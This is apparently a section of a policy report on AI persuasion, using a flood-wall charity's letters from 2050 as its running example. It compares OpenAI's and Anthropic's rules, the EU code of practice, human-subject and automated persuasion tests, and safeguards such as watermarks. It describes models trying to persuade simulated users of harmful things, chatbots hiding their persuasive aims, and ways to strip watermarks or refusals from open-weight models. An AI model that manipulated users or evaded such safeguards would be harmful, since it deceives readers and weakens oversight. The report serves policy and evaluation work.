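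Suppose first that a fundraiser at the charity asks the model for a moving story about a family in 2050. The fundraiser chooses the aim, reads the draft and is responsible for what the charity publishes. The fundraiser also already knows the other side, so the model doesn't need to argue it. The developer's main duty is to the eventual readers, who aren't part of the conversation, and the model shouldn't help deceive them.

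Next, the charity gives its website a chatbot that speaks as a girl from 2050 and tries to win support for the wall. The AI now persuades people directly, nobody checks its replies before visitors read them, and only the charity has seen its instructions. Visitors need to know who runs the chatbot and what it is trying to get them to do.

The case for restraint is strongest when an ordinary AI assistant adds a moral appeal that the user has no reason to expect. Suppose a resident asks an assistant to compare home insurance policies, and it adds a description of a child drowning in 2050. Because there is no campaigner to question, the developer alone is responsible.

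### Persuasive writing on request

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that the company revised in October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. The model, now called GPT, can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override this objectivity, so that a model's stance doesn't change with the mood of a conversation. A request for a story supporting the wall is such an instruction.

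Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company rewrote it in January 2026 and moved away from a simple list of rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, although it accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. Under the constitution, persuasive writing that a user requests doesn't count as lying, and Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold.

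Both companies would therefore let their models write the matched story. A model with information that the charity would present Elena as a real survivor should refuse to create her, but models rarely have information about how their text will be used. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges this limit for spam and scams in the previous version of the Spec, and relies on its usage policies, which apply to the customer rather than the model.

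OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, the ban could cover a letter written as if from 2050 that asks councillors for a flood wall. Anthropic used to have a similar ban, but since September 2025 it has allowed campaign and lobbying material that isn't deceptive and doesn't target particular voters.

OpenAI's rules for its model are looser than its rules for customers. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a ban on "the targeted manipulation of political views" among the rules of the 2025 Spec that users couldn't override. The rule still let the model write persuasive political material for a general audience. The model could write a stirring speech for the flood bill, but it couldn't tailor the speech to mothers in one district. A campaign that used even the general speech would break the usage policies.

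Usage policies work only if the company notices a breach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank, whose index of national "sovereignty" rated Russia favorably. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people. A small charity that used AI to invent one survivor would be much harder to spot.

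### Chatbots that persuade the public

OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. Instructions from a developer, OpenAI's term for a business that builds a product on the model, outrank those from the product's users, so a developer can tell the chatbot to argue for the wall.

The business has to give the instruction explicitly, but in the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells the model to keep the wording of such instructions private by default. OpenAI also notes that users may not know about them or share the business's goals. This secrecy matters because the political chatbot in an earlier experiment lost about half its influence when people could read its instructions. OpenAI promises users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products that they can see the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it.

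OpenAI commits not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, a limit that applies to every business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October revision left this commitment unchanged. The commitment doesn't define manipulation. Susser and colleagues would consider a chatbot manipulative if it hid its aim but used only true and relevant facts, while Noggle probably wouldn't.

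Anthropic's constitution includes some protections that a business can't switch off. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and must not manipulate users against their interests, for instance with false urgency or threats. The second rule leaves a gap because it covers only manipulation that goes against users' interests. A visitor who signs a petition for a useful wall may have lost nothing, even if the chatbot concealed why it was talking to them.

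A stricter rule would close most of this gap by requiring every persuasive chatbot to start by disclosing which business runs it and what that business wants the visitor to do. The business would not be able to remove the disclosure.

### Moral persuasion that nobody requested

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* discusses the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" in OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that the Earth is flat, and the model states the evidence but doesn't press the point. In 2025, the company put more weight on what its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls intellectual freedom. It wanted the model to discuss difficult subjects openly without steering users towards an agenda of its own.

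The 2026 revision gives the model more room to use judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation. But OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". This warning also applies to letters from 2050. GPT may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

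OpenAI also has its own reason to want this limit. It writes that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic takes a similar position. Under its constitution, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues and may decline to share them when asked. This applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ, not to settled facts. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is close to the test of openness about method.

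The difficult cases fall between a clear request and no request. Suppose someone asks an assistant which eggs are the best value. The cheapest may come from caged hens, and many shoppers would want to know that. One sentence about the cages seems helpful, whereas a speech in the voice of a suffering hen would exploit a question about prices. It is hard to write a rule for where between the two the model should stop. Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the Spec's new examples are obvious for several reasons at once, so the model can't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict.

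### One system and many advocates

An animal charity is free to describe the hen's suffering to anyone who will listen, so it may seem odd to hold an AI system to a stricter standard. The usual argument is that the system talks to everyone. Suppose that 100 advocates each exaggerate in their own direction, typically by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If their errors are independent and the public hears them all equally, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about

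10 ÷ √100 = 1 point.

A single system with the same 10-point bias pushes all its users in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. Anthropic argues similarly in its constitution that consistent mistakes compound because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

Human advocates influence one another, and some reach far more people than others. National broadcasters and churches have long moved millions of people towards one moral view, so in reach, AI systems seem to differ from human advocates only in degree. Competition between AI companies should also help prevent one moral view from dominating, though less than competition between charities does, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

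The better reason to think that AI differs in kind is that its influence is hard to see. Critics can read a published editorial and answer it, but users see only their own conversations with an assistant, so a slight bias across millions of conversations could go unnoticed for a long time. The effects of a single conversation fade, but this is only partly reassuring because an assistant can return to the subject every day.

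It is also unclear whose moral view the system should promote. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that members of the public agreed with rankings based on its Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around certain subjects, including political content. Vivid moral appeals are also most likely to matter on these subjects.

The reply is that staying silent also favours one side. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's view that refusing to discuss a topic is a form of agenda. The same applies to tone. If an assistant describes everyone in the same flat language, users can still easily picture Bloom's struggling driver but not the people of 2050. Hens and future people can't ask an assistant to make their case. In 1800, an assistant that summarised both sides of the slavery debate in neutral terms would have left out much of what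 mattered.

This is a good argument against a rule that AI should never make suffering vivid. Such a rule would also favour campaigns that can afford professional writers. The argument is weaker as a defence of vivid appeals that nobody requested, because a model can correct the omission by mentioning the people or animals affected and offering to say more. The slavery example can also be used against unrequested appeals, since an assistant trained on the respectable opinion of 1800 might well have volunteered moving stories about ruined plantation owners.

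### What counts as a failure

Evaluators can count how often a model tries to manipulate people, measure how often it succeeds, or estimate how much harm would result. These methods can give different results, and the companies' policies also differ.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies.

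The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on labelling, is closer to Google's approach. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines this manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that could hold millions of tailored conversations might meet this definition, but one charity's letter is far too small in scale.

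Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. In Europe, OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk that it no longer tracks under its own framework.

### Tests on people

Developers can test how a model influences people by comparing its conversations with neutral ones, as researchers did with the chatbots that argued for policies. Google DeepMind reported a large set of such tests in 2026, with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence decisions about public policy, money and health. Its success varied with the subject and the country, and the versions that used manipulative tactics most often were not consistently the most successful. An evaluator who only counts manipulative tactics could therefore miss a model that influences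 people while using few of them.

Measuring the wrong outcome can be just as misleading. In the first of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Across 15 versions of the AI, the answers correlated strongly with how far opinions moved (0.87) but not with how many people signed (−0.15). The persuasion strategy made a large difference to opinions but a fairly small one to signatures. A company that measured only changes in opinion might restrict the fact-heavy versions and approve others that were better at getting people to act.

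These tests measure what happens once a person is listening. The petition conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is getting people's attention, more than choosing the right technique. Researchers also can't ethically run some experiments, such as trying to make people lose their savings.

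### Automated graders

Automated tests avoid both the cost and the ethical problem. One model plays the persuader, another may play the target, and a third grades the conversation. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI used this method to count persuasion attempts and found that many leading models, when asked, would often try to persuade a simulated user of something harmful.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against the developers' own published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 per cent of the time but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without a lecture, so a model can be even-handed in its own answers and still help a user to manipulate voters. These models are now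 old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

OpenAI published its own tests, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. They cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models did better, although OpenAI notes that this is partly because it judged older models by rules written after their release. Constantin reports that the company still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

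A grader can recognise a forbidden tactic more reliably than it can predict whether the tactic would work on a person. In 2024, Anthropic had a model rate the persuasiveness of arguments, and the ratings poorly predicted how much the arguments changed real people's views. Simulated people are no more reliable, since they greatly overreacted in the climate experiment.

Graders can also compare a model's answers to paired requests. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether a model gives equally good answers to requests for the same help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 per cent, although the main grader was a Claude model. The method would suit future scenarios well. An evaluator could ask a model to write one letter as a flood victim in 2050 and another as someone left without a hospital because the money went to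 the wall, then check whether it wrote both with equal skill and care for the evidence.

### Technical safeguards

Developers can also build protections into a model's output. Each of these protections is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model can't see how people use it and can't ban their accounts.

Provenance marks record where a file came from. Some are signed data attached to the file, such as Content Credentials, which a screenshot removes. Others are invisible watermarks in the content itself, such as Google's SynthID, which survive more editing, though thorough rewriting or translation can erase a watermark in text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Provenance data may be more useful on real photographs.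 If Amnesty's photographers had cameras that signed each picture, a government would find it harder to dismiss the evidence as fake.

A model can refuse to use data about people's private lives to target them, but a child's name and age are the same input whether a parent typed them in or a charity bought them. A blanket refusal would also have blocked the letters from 2050 and the As-If Machine, whose participants supplied the details themselves. Asking the business to confirm that readers agreed to the use of their data is a reasonable compromise, although a dishonest business will confirm it falsely.

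Open tools make the refusal easier to avoid. Ashkinaze and colleagues have published the code for the As-If Machine for other researchers to use. A single text file sets the scenario, the personal questions, the models and their instructions, and the software then builds the web pages. Someone with harmful intentions could probably use it with an open-weight model. The damage might be modest if personal details add as little to such stories as they did to political arguments.

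Developers could also have their models attach probabilities and sources to any realistic scenario. This would have fixed the worst fault of the extreme story, but a model might invent a probability, which could mislead readers more than giving none. The model should include only published estimates it can cite, and otherwise note that it found none. A campaigner can still delete the probabilities before printing the letter, or tell an open-weight model to leave them out. The safeguard works best in company-hosted chatbots, where the company can include the probabilities in every reply.

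Offering an opposing scenario is harder than it looks, because somebody has to choose which one. The flood wall might take money from a hospital, from the lowest houses or from nothing in particular. A model that always finds an opposing scenario will sometimes make a weak case look equal to a strong one. The offer also does little good if only the fundraiser sees it. A persuasive chatbot could instead let visitors ask for the best case against the wall, and give them an honest answer even if the charity would prefer otherwise. Open-weight models may even help, because opponents with little money can use them to write their own scenarios.

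Open weights matter less for moral persuasion that nobody requested, because that risk comes mainly from assistants with huge audiences. The companies that run them can change the assistants' behaviour for everyone at once.
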